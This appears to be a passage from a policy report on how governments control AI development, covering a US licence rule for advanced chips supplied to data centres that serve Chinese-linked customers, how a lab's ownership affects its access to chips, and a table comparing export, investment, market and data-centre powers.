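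The United States also has some control over data centres through the chips inside them. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project whose chips they could identify. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers that are subsidiaries if their ultimate parent is from one of these countries, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

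The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles), or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At the efficiency typical of large training runs, those chips would need about five years to repeat the London lab's latest run, so the rule covers customers far smaller than frontier developers. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together centres that work as a single network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between two linked buildings.

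Ownership also affects how this rule applies. If a Chinese company bought the London lab, a British data centre might need an American licence to obtain chips for the lab's next model, even if the building, staff and research stayed where they were. An American parent would make some chips easier to obtain. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts qualifying companies with American parents if the exporter reports the shipment. A founder choosing between buyers would have to consider how each would affect the lab's access to chips.

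### Comparing the powers

Powers that governments can use quickly tend to give companies little protection. Lutnick's order took effect the day he signed it, without a hearing for Anthropic or a published standard for it to meet. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from first draft to law, but developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The table compares these powers with ownership control. None of these powers can recall model weights that a developer has already published.

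| Power | What it reaches | Who holds it | How fast it works | How companies avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership control, through investment screening | A change of owner, and later decisions if approval comes with conditions | States where the developer has a business or assets; Britain also covers suppliers to its customers | Weeks or months | Hiring the staff, licensing the technology or buying a small stake |
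| Export order | Models, weights and foreign users, within disputed legal limits | Home state of the developer or its parent | Hours | Building the model abroad without that state's technology |
| Outbound investment control | Money and expertise from the state's own investors | Investors' home state | At once for a listed activity; a year or more for new rules | Raising money in other countries |
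| Market rules, such as the EU AI Act | Models on sale in the market | Any state or bloc with customers worth keeping | Years to pass; weeks or months to enforce | Leaving the market or using the model only in-house |
| Testing by agreement | Models that a developer shares or sells to the public | Any state with skilled testers | Days or weeks | Refusing access or giving it after release |
| Authority over data centres | Training and use on particular machines | State where the machines are; operator's home state; the United States through its chips | Hours for a shutdown, if the law allows one | Moving the work, using other chips or staying below a threshold |
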